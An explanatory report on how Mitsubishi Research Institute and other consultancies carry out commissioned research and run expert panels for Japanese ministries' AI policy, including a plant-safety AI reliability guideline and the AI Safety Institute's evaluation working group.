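# Mitsubishi Research Institute as contract researcher and secretariat for Japanese AI policy

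## What the institute is and how ministries buy policy research

Mitsubishi Research Institute, Inc. (MRI, 三菱総合研究所) is a think tank and consulting company in Tokyo, listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Japanese ministries pay it to do research, help draft policies and plans, and provide administrative support for panels of outside experts. MRI is the secretariat for one such panel, the working group on AI safety evaluation at Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI). It also advises private companies, and its corporate group runs a large computer-services business that has little to do with policy.

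Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) gives its history in its annual securities report for the year to September 2023, 三菱総合研究所's *有価証券報告書* (2023). Twenty-seven companies founded MRI in May 1970, with capital of 500 million yen, to mark the centenary of the Mitsubishi business. Four of them became equal largest shareholders: Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Mitsubishi Bank (now MUFG Bank), the trading house Mitsubishi Corporation, and Mitsubishi Electric. MRI listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange's Second Section in September 2009 and has been on the Prime Market since April 2022.

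No single shareholder dominates the institute today. According to 三菱総合研究所's *半期報告書* (2026), the half-year report filed in April 2026, the largest holding at the end of March was a trust bank's custody account, with 7.77 per cent. Mitsubishi Corporation and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries each held 6.07 per cent, Mitsubishi Electric 5.62 per cent, and the employees' shareholding association 4.97 per cent. But eight of the ten largest holders, counting the employees' association, have Mitsubishi in their Japanese names, and together they own about 36 per cent.

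The MRI group has two segments, which depend on the government to different degrees. The think-tank and consulting segment had 1,423 employees in September 2023. Its government work covers transport, communications, health care, education, energy, the environment and science policy, and its private clients buy advice on strategy, personnel and IT. The IT services segment had 3,005 employees and builds and runs systems, many of them for banks and card companies. In the year to September 2023, government customers accounted for 30.9 per cent of the group's sales of 122.1 billion yen, and the financial industry for 45.6 per cent.

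In the six months to March 2026, MRI earned 27.2 billion yen from government customers, or 37 per cent of group sales of 72.6 billion. Government was the main customer of the think-tank segment, which is more relevant to policy research, and accounted for 25.1 billion of its 33.6 billion yen in sales, or 75 per cent. The government share runs high in that half of the year because the Japanese fiscal year ends in March and many government projects fall due then, so 75 per cent should not be taken as the segment's annual share.

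In 2023 MRI warned investors that it could lose government contracts to rivals. It said ministries had become stricter about conduct that obstructs competition and about transparent accounting, so it could lose business over a lapse. It also warned that customers might use generative AI to do the surveys and analysis they now pay MRI to do. By April 2026 the company was more optimistic about demand. It told investors that it had strengths or a track record in at least 13 of the 17 fields in the government's growth strategy, and it singled out "AI and semiconductors" as one that matched its own priorities.

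### A think tank that sells by the project

"Think tank" is a loose term in Japan. The research foundation NIRA surveyed the country's policy institutes for some thirty years, but its *シンクタンクの動向* (2008) acknowledges that it never had a firm definition and that the organisations it counted varied enormously in legal form, purpose and size. MRI was one of many think tanks founded around 1970, a year that came to be known as "think tank year one". The long boom was faltering, and pollution and crowded cities were in the news. Most of the new institutes were corporate offshoots involved in computing. Nomura Research Institute was founded a little earlier, in 1965, and the forerunner of today's Japan Research Institute in 1969.

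Older institutes relied on wealthy donors instead. The textile magnate Ohara Magosaburo used his own fortune to set up the Ohara Institute for Social Research in 1919, and his family supported it for three decades. When the money ran short after the war, it merged into Hosei University, where it still works as a research centre and archive. The Tokyo Institute for Municipal Research, which prided itself on financial independence, started in 1922 with a gift from Yasuda Zenjiro, another rich man.

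MRI tells investors that customers' requirements determine the specification and content of each project. In paid work, its researchers therefore have less room to choose a question and publish an unwelcome answer than a donor or university might allow. MRI also funds some research itself. Its think-tank segment spent 1.2 billion yen on research and development in the year to September 2023, against sales of 50.5 billion yen, and part of the spending went on new commercial services. The company describes its self-funded research and recommendations as the start of a process that continues through policy design for ministries to working services.

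Gift-funded research is not necessarily more stable. NIRA lists several closures after 2000, including a farm-policy institute that lost its state subsidies and a foreign-policy institute that ran out of funds. Sumitomo Life's research institute also closed, in 2005, despite having a corporate parent.

### Advisory councils and study groups

Ministries put questions to panels of professors, lawyers, executives and association representatives, and officials draw on the discussion when they draft laws. Ministries rarely turn a consultant's report directly into law. The panels take two legal forms. *アドボカシー・チャネルとしての諮問機関*, a Hitotsubashi University paper by 尾田 (Oda), compares the two as channels through which companies can reach policymakers.

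An advisory council is established by law or cabinet order, so officials cannot create or abolish one on their own. Rules also limit their choice of members. Nobody may sit on more than three other councils at once, women should hold at least 30 per cent of seats, and terms last about two years with a cap on renewals. A study group has no legal basis. Senior officials, usually bureau chiefs or above, convene it and choose its members freely. Its conclusions are not binding, and any effect on policy is indirect.

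Officials often get around the rigidity of the council system by creating a new subcommittee or working group under an existing council. In 2008 only 36 policy-making councils met, but they and their subcommittees totaled 583 bodies. Earlier counts had missed nearly all of the subcommittees.

Oda gathered the dates of 57,441 meetings by 4,718 bodies between January 2001 and March 2013, mostly from ministry websites, and counted each subcommittee separately. Because ministries had deleted many older pages, the years from 2008 to 2012 give the safest comparison:

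| Bodies that met at least once | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy-making councils and their subcommittees | 583 | 456 |
| Study groups | 554 | 550 |
| Councils that administer existing laws, and their subcommittees | 283 | 281 |

Study groups overtook policy-making councils after 2009 because almost every ministry kept its study groups while its councils declined in number. Oda describes this as a move towards study groups, which is true only in relative terms, since ministries were not convening more of them. Oda tentatively suggests that shrinking budgets and staff left officials with less capacity to run councils.

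Study groups, the informal type, made up 60 per cent of the bodies active in those five years at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and 58 per cent at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the two ministries that matter most here. The median study group in Oda's data met five times over about six months, while the median policy-making council or subcommittee met seven times over about a year. A study group that short can begin and finish within one budget year, and so within one support contract. The data stop well before the recent surge in AI policymaking. They also leave out panels that several ministries run jointly, which is a real gap because MIC and METI issue AI guidelines together.

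Oda treats commissioned studies as a separate channel, in which a ministry orders a report from a think tank without needing a law that provides for it. This is formally quite distinct from asking a panel, though the two can appear together in the budget.

### One programme, from budget line to review sheet

A commission starts as a line in a ministry's budget. Outsiders can later trace the spending through the project review sheet, an annual public form on which the ministry reports a programme's budget, results and payees. For example, the 2020 sheet from MIC (総務省 in Japanese), *令和2年度行政事業レビューシート*, covers its research on "AI networking" in fiscal 2019 (April 2019 to March 2020). MIC uses this term for AI systems that connect with one another over the internet and other networks. It wanted to study the social and economic effects and bring the results to the G7 and the OECD.

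MIC gave the programme 51 million yen for its first year from a budget item for research on information and communications technology. The programme was due to end in fiscal 2021. MIC argued that the work was a job for the state because governments conduct the debate at the G7 and the OECD and must take responsibility for the material used in it, though it then hired private firms to produce much of that material.

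Next, officials write a specification of the work the ministry wants. For an open tender they must publish a notice, so firms and members of the public can get the details before the deadline. Someone reading the review sheet a year later finds only the title of each contract and MIC's assurance that it limited the specifications to what the programme needed.

The ministry must also choose a type of tender. In a lowest-price tender, the cheapest qualified bid wins. In an overall-evaluation tender, officials score the technical proposal as well as the price, which suits research because a low price doesn't make up for a poor report. Ministries can also negotiate with the winner of a proposal contest or award a contract without competition, but MIC put all six contracts out to open tender. They were service contracts (ukeoi), under which a firm agrees to deliver finished work for a price.

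| Work | Firm | Paid (million yen) | Tender |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Study of policies for an "inclusive AI economy and society" | InfoCom Research | 9.8 | Overall evaluation |
| Study of the outlook for AI use and of how to apply MIC's AI utilisation guidelines | Japan Research Institute | 8.3 | Overall evaluation |
| Support for MIC's expert conference on the AI network society (two half-year contracts) | OMC | 2.1 and 1.5 | Lowest price |
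| Planning and running an international symposium | MM Research Institute | 5.1 | Overall evaluation |
| Invitations and related work for the symposium | OMC | 1.1 | Lowest price |

MRI is not among the payees. The example shows how the system works but does not show MRI's share of it in any year.

MIC bought research and meeting support separately. Two research firms earned 18.1 million yen for studies, while OMC, chosen on price alone, earned 3.6 million yen for supporting the expert conference. The separation was incomplete, because InfoCom Research's costs included the expenses of holding study meetings, along with staff time for analysis and report writing, a questionnaire survey that it bought in, and fees and travel. So a research contract can include a small expert group of its own. The sheet shows these cost headings for the largest payee in each of the two spending categories, but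 not who ran the questionnaire or who attended the meetings.

Four of the six contracts drew only one bidder, and the other two drew two each. The winning-bid ratio, which is the winning price as a percentage of the ministry's ceiling, ranged from 83.9 to 100 per cent. A ratio of 100 per cent does not by itself prove that the ministry overpaid, since the ceiling may have been tight, but with one bidder there is no competing bid to compare the price with.

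MIC explained that it had asked several firms for estimates and that they then decided not to bid, citing staffing and other reasons. This is believable, because government work bunches up towards the March deadline and a firm may well have nobody free for a contract worth a few million yen. According to MRI's accounts, its group had sales of 45.9 billion yen in the first three months of 2023 but only 23.6 billion in the next three. Outsiders cannot check MIC's explanation, however, because it names neither the firms that declined nor the losing bidders.

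MIC spent 28 million of the 51 million yen, or 55 per cent. It did not spend the rest because the pandemic led it to cancel, at short notice, a symposium due in March 2020. MIC ended the contracts and paid 6.2 million yen for work already done. It estimated that spending would have reached 48 million yen if the symposium had gone ahead. The symposium would then have cost about 26 million yen, more than both studies together. For the following year MIC planned to spend 11 million yen on one study and 30 million on two events, so much of this programme's "research" money was for events.

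Delivery and publication are the hardest steps to trace. MIC reported using the studies in domestic deliberations to help it take part in discussions at the OECD and elsewhere. It measured the programme's success by the number of international bodies whose discussions drew on the issues and remedies the programme had identified, but that count does not show which findings changed anyone's mind. The sheet also does not contain the reports, so anyone who wants to compare a contractor's text with the policy that followed has to search for the report by title or request it under the information disclosure law.

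In the review, which comes last, MIC's internal team told the programme's officials to make spending more efficient, and the officials promised to keep using open tenders and to look for more bidders. Kusunoki Shigeki, the outside expert on the form, had no particular comment.

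## How the institute runs an expert group: plant safety and AI safety evaluation

A contractor that supports an expert group may help to form it, write the papers its members discuss, and draft the document they eventually endorse. This is a much bigger job than the one OMC did for MIC's conference. MRI has had this role in at least two AI projects: a guideline on AI in oil and chemical plants, and AISI's working group on AI safety evaluation.

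### What the contractor does, and what it leaves to others

The most detailed job description is in IPA's *「AIセーフティ評価技術・事業実証推進業務」に係る一般競争入札 入札説明書* (2025), the tender documents for running AISI's working group. IPA is the Information-technology Promotion Agency, the public body that houses AISI. Under its specification the work divides roughly like this:

| Stage | Contractor | Officials and experts |
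|---|---|---|
| Before a meeting | Advises on lead companies, arranges dates and confidentiality agreements, drafts the papers and sends them out three working days ahead | Ministries recommend members and AISI's steering committee approves them; IPA settles the topic with the contractor and approves the papers |
| During it | Runs the session and keeps the discussion moving | Members discuss and try to agree |
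| After it | Sends minutes to IPA within three working days, writes up points of agreement, drafts guides | IPA approves the minutes before members get them; members have to agree to the outputs; IPA inspects and publishes the results |

The contractor begins to shape the group while bidding. Each bidder had to name candidate lead companies for the subgroups, and IPA would disqualify a proposal that left them out. Officials can still refuse a candidate.

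The winner had about two months from the group's start to draft a "vision paper" of roughly ten pages, setting out the group's aims, open problems and roadmap. At one meeting a month, members would have met only two or three times by then. They could change the draft, though it is usually harder to notice what a draft leaves out than to amend what it includes.

IPA also required the contractor to check members' statements against the literature, interview other experts where necessary, and build and run software tests. At the end, the contractor had to set out the points of agreement in about 30 pages, with concrete recommendations.

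IPA controls the work through approvals and a meeting with the contractor roughly every two weeks. Copyright passes to IPA when the work is complete, and the contractor promises not to assert an author's moral rights, which in Japan include the right to be named. AISI can therefore publish a guide under its name alone even if a consultant wrote most of it. The contractor may publish results only with IPA's written consent and under a label that identifies them as the product of an IPA project.

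### The plant guideline and the firm behind it

Japan's oil and chemical plants have ageing equipment, and the veterans who know how to maintain it are retiring. AI could take over some of the monitoring, but plant owners had no accepted way to show that an AI system was reliable enough for important equipment. In November 2020 the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA, part of MIC), the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) and METI issued a guideline to fill this gap. They have coordinated since 2014 through a council on preventing disasters at petroleum complexes. FDMA's press release, *プラント保安分野におけるAI信頼性評価ガイドライン等* (2020), credits the guideline to this council and does not mention MRI.

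METI's *令和２年度新エネルギー等の保安規制高度化事業（プラントIT化促進に向けた調査）報告書* (2021), the final report on a fiscal 2020 commission, documents MRI's role. The cover names only three divisions, but the closing page lists the same three under MRI's company name. So MRI wrote the report, and the description of the meetings below is based on the contractor's own account of its work.

MRI's work under the same commission varied from meeting to meeting. When the METI minister met the heads of industry associations for half an hour in June 2020, MRI prepared participants' CVs, tested the video connections and took the minutes. MRI also supported the ministry secretariat for a committee of five companies that worked with METI on an action plan for high-pressure gas safety. It set dates, collected papers, tracked attendance and wrote summaries.

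MRI was the secretariat for the AI guideline. It formed the panel, handled the appointment of the chair and members, planned each agenda, and wrote and presented the papers. It then took the minutes, gathered comments, and wrote and revised the guideline in response. The panel held eight meetings between April 2020 and March 2021, all closed to the public. Seven were online and one was by correspondence. The government bodies published the first edition five days after the seventh meeting.

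MRI took the structure from a guideline on machine-learning quality by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), and worked with people involved in that guideline to adapt it to plants. It also added requirements for industrial processes from a guideline by a consortium on AI product quality.

MRI then helped promote the guideline. It explained the text and handled questions at an online seminar in January 2021, for which 1,396 people registered. It also had the guideline translated into English and compiled a companion volume on 12 successful AI projects.

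### Three kinds of quality

In MHLW's *プラント保安分野のAI導入促進の取り組み*, an overview of the first edition, reliability means that an AI system delivers the quality people expect of it in safety and productivity. The guideline breaks this into three layers:

- **Quality in use** is what the whole system, including its machine-learning component, should achieve in the plant.
- **External quality** is what the machine-learning component has to do for the system to achieve it.
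- **Internal quality** is what developers have to get right in the data, the model, and the way they install and operate it.

A company first decides what it wants from the system, then turns that into demands on the machine-learning component and sets a level for each demand. Risk avoidance, which concerns human or financial harm from a wrong judgement, has four levels, and performance, which concerns efficient operation and inspection, has three. These levels determine which of three internal quality levels applies, and the developers then meet the requirements for that level.

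The guideline applies the method to five typical uses:

| Use case | What the system does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe thickness | Predicts thickness from the flow and contents of the pipe | Replace pipes at the right time |
| Pipe images | Decides from photographs which pipes need visual inspection | Reduce inspectors' workload |
| Equipment deterioration | Predicts wear in parts of a particular machine | Replace parts at the right time |
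| Early signs of abnormality | Detects signs of trouble in the plant | Avoid shutdowns caused by accidents |
| Optimising operation | Suggests operating settings | Maintain or improve output and quality |

In abnormality detection, for example, risk avoidance means that the system should almost never report "normal" when there are signs of trouble. Performance means that false alarms should stay below a set rate so that operators don't waste time on them. These goals conflict because a more sensitive detector will usually raise more false alarms. Under the guideline, training data should cover normal operation thoroughly but need not include every kind of abnormality, since such data would be hard to collect when plants have few accidents.

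Safeguards outside the AI also count. If a separate safety mechanism and a human operator would both stop a dangerous setting from taking effect, developers of an optimisation system do not need to make the chance of it suggesting one close to zero. Because the method treats the AI as one part of a plant, a company will probably set the AI's requirements too high if it leaves out the other safeguards, and will set them too low if it overrates those safeguards.

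### One assessment: corrosion on pipes

The second edition came with seven completed assessments. MRI supported three of them under the METI commission. The instrument maker Yokogawa Electric did two, on pipe thickness and catalyst deterioration, and Mitsubishi Chemical did the third with the electronics company NEC.

Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC assessed a system that looks for corrosion where pipes touch their support beams. Their goal for its quality in use was to keep inspectors from overlooking corrosion. The machine-learning component is a classifier trained and tested on photographs labelled by degree of corrosion. In operation, it grades each new photograph. A maintenance worker then looks at those marked as corroded and decides whether to inspect the pipe on site.

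By the guideline's logic, the dangerous error is a corroded pipe that the classifier marks as clean, because the worker checks only the photographs marked as corroded. A false alarm wastes a little time. Ordinary patrols continue alongside the system, so somebody may still notice corrosion that the classifier missed, and the company can take this into account when it sets the level of risk avoidance. That level determines how strict to be about internal quality, for example about whether the photographs cover enough kinds of corrosion. The METI report's summary omits the levels the companies chose.

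The purpose in this assessment differs from the one in the guideline's own use case, which is to reduce inspectors' workload. I think the difference matters because the purpose, chosen in the first step of the method, largely determines the level of risk avoidance needed. If a plant used the same classifier to decide which pipes inspectors could skip, nobody would look at a corroded pipe that the classifier had marked as clean, so the plant would presumably need a higher level of risk avoidance.

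MRI held regular meetings with the companies, helped them apply the guideline and used their feedback in the second edition. According to FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the March 2021 revision added an explanation of how AI assessment relates to established methods of analysing plant hazards and equipment failures, comments in the form companies use to record an assessment, answers to common questions, and the seven examples, which cover all five use cases. FDMA also wrote that adoption had widened since November, but gave no figures.

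### Later use by NITE and in nuclear power

A year later, the National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), a public testing body, proposed using the record form for applicants whose technology had no field data yet (NITE, 2022). These applicants would check their own AI systems with the form, and NITE would review their answers. Where field data existed, NITE would look mainly at the training data and the rate of wrong judgements in the field, and use of the guideline would be optional.

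MRI staff have also adapted the method for nuclear power, this time under their own names. *原子力分野のAI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発* (Kawai, Onodera and colleagues, 2024) bases a draft approach to nuclear AI on the plant guideline. The conference abstract has six authors from MRI and four from Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy, Nuclear Engineering and the University of Tokyo. The approach keeps the three layers but changes how a company sets the level of risk avoidance, because nuclear risks differ from those of ordinary industry. The procedure includes a simple table that combines the severity of the harm from a wrong judgement with the chance that a person would prevent it.

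The researchers had not yet tried this on a real AI system. METI's energy agency funded the work, but they state that the views are their own, not the agency's. The abstract shows that commissioned work can continue after the contract ends, since three years later MRI researchers were adapting the guideline with public money from another programme.

### AISI's working group

Japan AISI set up its working group in March 2025 to get companies to use the evaluation methods in its guides. AISI listed MRI as the group's secretariat in slides for a Cabinet Office meeting. The slides are undated but cover plans for fiscal 2026 onwards.

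The group has four subgroups. Two cover specific sectors, healthcare and robotics, and two cover cross-sector topics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether something meets a standard). Government ministries and five public research and technology bodies, including IPA, attend as observers. According to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), more than 30 organisations take part.

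IPA's first contract for this work ran until 23 March 2026. It called for about 12 meetings of the main group and ten of each of at least four subgroups, so the contractor had to plan for at least 52 meetings in a year. IPA used an overall-evaluation tender, with up to 230 points for the technical proposal and 115 for price. The price score was 115 × (1 − bid ÷ ceiling price), so cutting a bid by a tenth of the ceiling would add 11.5 points. Experience of running groups with both public and private members was worth up to 15 points. That criterion favours a firm like MRI, although it is also a sensible one for choosing a secretariat.

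Tender documents come before the award, so they contain neither the winner nor the price. MRI's position as secretariat makes it the likely winner.

The money probably came from the Cabinet Office through METI and IPA. Under METI's January 2025 plan, *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業*, the Cabinet Office transfers funds to METI, METI passes them to IPA as an operating grant, and IPA pays firms. One firm, chosen by open call, would carry out surveys and run a working group. The timing fits IPA's tender a month later. The sectors fit less well, because the plan covers healthcare, infrastructure and disaster response but does not list robotics. The plan also gives no amounts.

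The working group published its vision paper in June 2025. Its subgroups have since chosen use cases and run evaluation trials, and they presented their work in October 2025 and March 2026. The conformity subgroup worked with a committee of accreditation and standards experts to study how people and machines work together. The robotics subgroup made a video and took part in an international robot exhibition.

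IPA advertised the next year's work in February 2026 in its *「信頼とイノベーションが両立するAI社会の実現に向けた事業実証ワーキング活動の推進業務」に係る一般競争入札 入札説明書* (2026). The contract runs to 17 March 2027 and requires at least one new subgroup, 12 meetings for each existing one, and updates to the vision paper. IPA now wants the outputs to be based on actual tests as far as possible, including tests on real robots where a subgroup needs them. Members may keep the rights to some of their work if they have good reason. Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), a slide deck from July, shows the same four subgroups but names no contractor, so it is not evidence that MRI kept the work.

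### Why AISI needs a contractor

AISI had only about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. It put the UK institute's staff at about 200, and those of the US institute and the EU's AI Office at about 60 each. AISI says it has difficulty recruiting because AI specialists are scarce and public-sector pay is limited. One of its six teams plans and coordinates the working group alongside other duties, and it seems unlikely that such a small office could also prepare 52 meetings and write the guides.

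METI wrote in its January 2026 plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*, that AISI's staff and budget were weak and that its safety and security functions were therefore inadequate. METI was arguing for more money, so it had a reason to stress the weakness, but the staff numbers support the claim. The cabinet's AI plan of December 2025 calls for AISI to double its staff immediately.

More money may not reduce outsourcing. Under the January plan, IPA would commission firms to develop safety-testing tools, create datasets, write evaluation software and study certification schemes.

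### How much of the drafting was MRI's

MRI reported to METI that it had written and revised the plant guideline, so it is fair to call MRI the drafter. It is harder to credit MRI with the main ideas, because AIST supplied the structure, and panel members and companies asked for changes. The panel met in private, so outsiders cannot tell which passages the experts changed or which of MRI's proposals were dropped.

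The evidence on AISI's working group is weaker, because most of it shows what IPA ordered, not what MRI did. It is strongest for the vision paper. MRI probably wrote at least the first draft, since IPA required the contractor to write one early in the project and AISI published one three months after setting up the group.

It is harder to tell who produces the sector guides, test scenarios and datasets. IPA told the contractor to produce them together with the members, while AISI credits industry experts in its slides with writing the guides and reports. Both could be true if the experts decide the content and MRI's staff write it up, but the division of work may well differ between subgroups, such as robotics and data quality.

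## Which AI commissions went to the institute and which to other firms

MRI drafted the plant guideline and is the secretariat of AISI's working group, but other firms held the contracts that can be traced for Japan's general rules on AI governance. Mizuho Research & Technologies, part of the Mizuho banking group, supported METI's work in fiscal 2021 and 2022. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) took over in fiscal 2023, when METI and MIC wrote the AI Guidelines for Business. PwC supported both ministries in fiscal 2024 and 2025.

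### The contractors behind the AI Guidelines for Business

Before the joint guidelines, METI had its own governance guidelines for companies using AI. Mizuho Research & Technologies (2022) describes its work on them in the final report on a METI commission that also covered rules for online commerce. Mizuho supported a study group on putting AI principles into practice, which met five times, and a working group of six experts, which met three times between April and June 2021. It prepared the papers, handled the administration and translated the guidelines into English. METI published the first version in July 2021 and a revised one in January 2022. Mizuho counts writing and revising the guidelines as part of the project, but it shared the secretariat with METI officials and does not specify how much of the drafting each did.

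The next year's contract focused more on research. Mizuho ran only three meetings and had no working group to support (Mizuho, 2023). It interviewed large Japanese companies about how they govern AI and studied policy in the United States, Britain, Singapore and the EU. The published report includes the foreign research but not the interview results.

Boston Consulting Group had a bigger job in fiscal 2023, when the ministries wanted to merge three existing Japanese guidelines into one and take account of generative AI. The firm's final report, *令和5年度デジタル取引環境整備事業(AIガバナンスのルールに関する調査研究及び検討会運営)* (2024), describes running a study group of 18 members and a working group of 11, most of them lawyers. The contract also covered merging and reorganising the guidelines and rewriting the text in response to the experts' comments.

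The working group first met in September 2023 and discussed who the guidelines were for, how to derive the principles and how the draft should flow. The working group and the study group each had three formal meetings. At its last meeting, in March 2024, the study group met with two MIC groups to discuss comments on the draft and the text of version 1.0. BCG also consulted members informally and through a mailing list, so the minutes of the six formal meetings would capture only part of the discussion. To keep the two ministries' work consistent, BCG met weekly with MIC and MIC's contractor, which BCG does not name.

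The research had two parts. BCG summarised five sets of principles from abroad:

- the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group
- the OECD's recommendation on AI
- UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics
- the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights
- the AI risk management framework of the US standards agency, NIST

The institute also collected examples of AI governance in practice, because experts had said that companies would need encouragement to use the guidelines. It worked with the ministries to pick organisations that were already active, including NEC, Toshiba, Panasonic and Fujitsu, and the ministries printed the examples in the annex. NEC had rated itself on a five-point scale against the 21 action targets in METI's earlier guidelines. The examples are useful to companies that want to copy them but show little about how an ordinary firm would cope.

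PwC was the contractor in fiscal 2024. It appears twice on the organisation chart in *令和６年度 AIネットワーク社会推進会議・AIガバナンス検討会 活動について* (2024), MIC's slides for a meeting on 18 December 2024, once under MIC and once under METI, IPA and AISI. The secretariat's tasks that year were to update the guidelines, promote them through seminars, follow developments in Japan and abroad, and survey companies. MIC does not separate PwC's tasks from those of its own officials. MIC's slides of March 2026 show the same arrangement for fiscal 2025, when the secretariat was preparing version 1.2 with new material on AI agents and physical AI.

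In the fiscal 2025 survey, 81 per cent of respondents' departments knew of the guidelines, up from 79 per cent a year earlier, and 46 per cent had used them. The secretariat had recruited respondents through industry associations, including one for deep learning and one for AI governance, so awareness among Japanese companies generally is probably lower. Respondents and panel members complained that the guidelines were too long, hard to search and vague. The secretariat proposed a user guide, explanatory videos and a chatbot.

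Many of the experts stayed on when the contractor changed. Watanabe Toshiya of the University of Tokyo chaired METI's study group under both Mizuho and BCG. Seven of the 18 people in BCG's study group, including Watanabe, had been in Mizuho's the year before, and four of the six members of Mizuho's working group returned for BCG's. A new contractor could therefore rely on people who knew the earlier text.

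Consulting firms also supplied some of the experts. A partner at the audit firm PwC Aarata sat on METI's groups in all three years before PwC became the contractor, and a specialist from Deloitte Tohmatsu Consulting sat on both of BCG's groups. MIC's charts list only "PwC", not the company within the group, so they do not show whether PwC Aarata held the later contracts.

### MIC's small contracts

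MIC divided its own AI research among many more firms. Its *令和4年度行政事業レビューシート* (2022) lists the fiscal 2021 payees for the same AI networking programme whose fiscal 2019 contracts included no work by MRI. MIC spent 40 million of the programme's 45 million yen. MM Research Institute received 14.4 million for an international symposium, and ten other firms shared 25.4 million. MRI was not among the 11 firms.

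The largest research contract, worth only 4.6 million yen, went to the IT firm Simplex for a study of AI principles and guidelines. InfoCom Research received 4.4 million to study how to value data, and NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting received 2.9 million to analyse and summarise foreign documents on AI. MIC also paid a law firm, Atsumi & Sakai, 1 million yen for research on AI regulation abroad. OMC and Tentosento together earned 6.4 million for supporting the expert conference, more than the value of any single research contract.

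MIC put seven of the contracts out to open tender, and two of those drew only one bidder, compared with four out of six in fiscal 2019. The small contracts it awarded without a competitive tender included the Atsumi & Sakai study and a second Simplex study, on how companies govern AI.

MRI was not a payee in fiscal 2020 either, according to MIC's *令和3年度行政事業レビューシート* (2021). Simplex received 4.7 million yen that year to study the use of AI in the pandemic, and Japan Research Institute received 3.3 million yen to study how individuals might use AI.

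### Surveys for the white paper

MRI did contribute research to another MIC product, the annual white paper on information and communications. It wrote *IoT時代におけるICT産業の構造分析とICTによる経済成長への多面的貢献の検証に関する調査研究 報告書* (2016), a study of the technology industry and economic growth in the age of the Internet of Things (IoT), the everyday objects and machines connected to the internet. *第4次産業革命における産業構造分析とIoT・AI等の進展に係る現状及び課題に関する調査研究報告書* (2017) has AI in its title. The National Diet Library lists MRI as its author, and MIC lists the study in the notes to that year's white paper, *平成29年版 情報通信白書* (2017).

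Even then, MRI shared this field with other firms. In March 2017 InfoCom Research delivered *IoT時代におけるICT経済の諸課題に関する調査研究 報告書* (2017), a parallel study for MIC of what Japanese industries needed to benefit from IoT. It covered training and organisational change and projected the effects up to 2030.

More recently, NTT Data Institute has been the main contractor. It delivered studies of new communications technology and digital use to MIC in March 2022, 2023 and 2024, and a study of digital adoption and its problems in March 2025.

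NTT Data Institute (2024) also did the survey behind the 2024 white paper's material on generative AI. In less than four months, it surveyed 1,030 people in Japan and 520 each in the United States, China, Germany and Britain, and interviewed five organisations and four outside experts. It passed part of the survey work to Macromill, which has its own panel of respondents. The questions covered how people used generative AI, what they hoped and feared from it, and which government measures to promote AI they supported. So a contractor can supply evidence on what the public wants from AI policy without supporting an expert group.

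### The commissions side by side

The table lists the main AI commissions. The prices come from MIC's review sheets, so the table gives them only for contracts under MIC's AI networking programme. "Both" means research and running a group.

| Fiscal year | Buyer | Subject | Contractor | Price (million yen) | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| 2016 | MIC | Industry, IoT and AI | MRI | – | Research |
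| 2020 | METI | AI reliability in oil and chemical plants | MRI | – | Both |
| 2020 | MIC | AI use in the pandemic | Simplex | 4.7 | Research |
| 2020 | MIC | Outlook for individuals' use of AI | Japan Research Institute | 3.3 | Research |
| 2021 | METI | METI's AI governance guidelines | Mizuho | – | Both |
| 2021 | MIC | AI principles and guidelines | Simplex | 4.6 | Research |
| 2021 | MIC | Foreign documents on AI | NTT Data Institute | 2.9 | Research |
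| 2021 | MIC | AI governance in companies | Simplex | 1.0 | Research |
| 2021 | MIC | AI regulation abroad | Atsumi & Sakai | 1.0 | Research |
| 2021 | MIC | Expert conference on the AI network society | OMC and Tentosento | 6.4 | Running a group |
| 2022 | METI | AI governance in Japan and abroad | Mizuho | – | Both |
| 2023 | METI | AI Guidelines for Business, first version | BCG | – | Both |
| 2023 | MIC | Survey on generative AI and other technology | NTT Data Institute | – | Research |
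| 2024 | MIC and METI | Update of the AI Guidelines for Business | PwC | – | Both |
| 2025 | MIC and METI | Update of the AI Guidelines for Business | PwC | – | Both |
| 2025 | IPA, for AISI | AI safety evaluation working group | MRI (probable winner of the tender) | – | Both |

MRI's two jobs as secretariat both concern the technical evaluation of AI systems, while a bank's research arm and two international consultancies worked on general governance rules. MRI's technical role fits its other work for MIC. In October 2024 it supplied a paper on social change and technology to a committee of MIC's advisory council on communications, with AI as one of four research fields alongside next-generation networks, quantum communications and cybersecurity. In 2025 it won an MIC commission close to AI policy, though not part of it, to test mobile communications for self-driving trucks on a motorway.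 It announced the commission with its partners in *総務省「新東名高速道路の一部区間における自動運転レベル４トラック実証と連携したV2N通信を用いたユースケース実証に関する検討事業」を受託* (2025).

Three AI commissions are too few to establish a speciality, though. MRI may have bid for the governance contracts and lost, or it may never have bid, which would imply something quite different about the firm. The published payee lists leave out losing bidders, so they don't show which happened.

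Contractors changed more often for the governance rules than for MIC's white paper research. Three firms supported METI's governance work in five years, while NTT Data Institute kept one MIC study for three years. BCG started when METI moved from its own guidelines to joint ones, so METI was buying somewhat different work. Both ministries' choice of PwC may have made coordination easier, since two contractors had needed weekly meetings to coordinate their work in fiscal 2023. But PwC's two years with both ministries also gave it recent experience of the whole document, which could help it in later tenders.

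### What the published records leave out

Some documents do not name the firm that worked on them. The cover of MIC's *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024), the first survey on the joint guidelines, lists only a ministry office, although PwC was the contractor that year. The cover of another MIC study, *ICTによるイノベーションと新たなエコノミー形成に関する調査研究 報告書* (2018), lists a "Social ICT Innovation Division" but no company, which is not enough to credit the work to MRI or anyone else. MIC's notes to the 2018 white paper include that study's survey of companies in four countries on AI and IoT.

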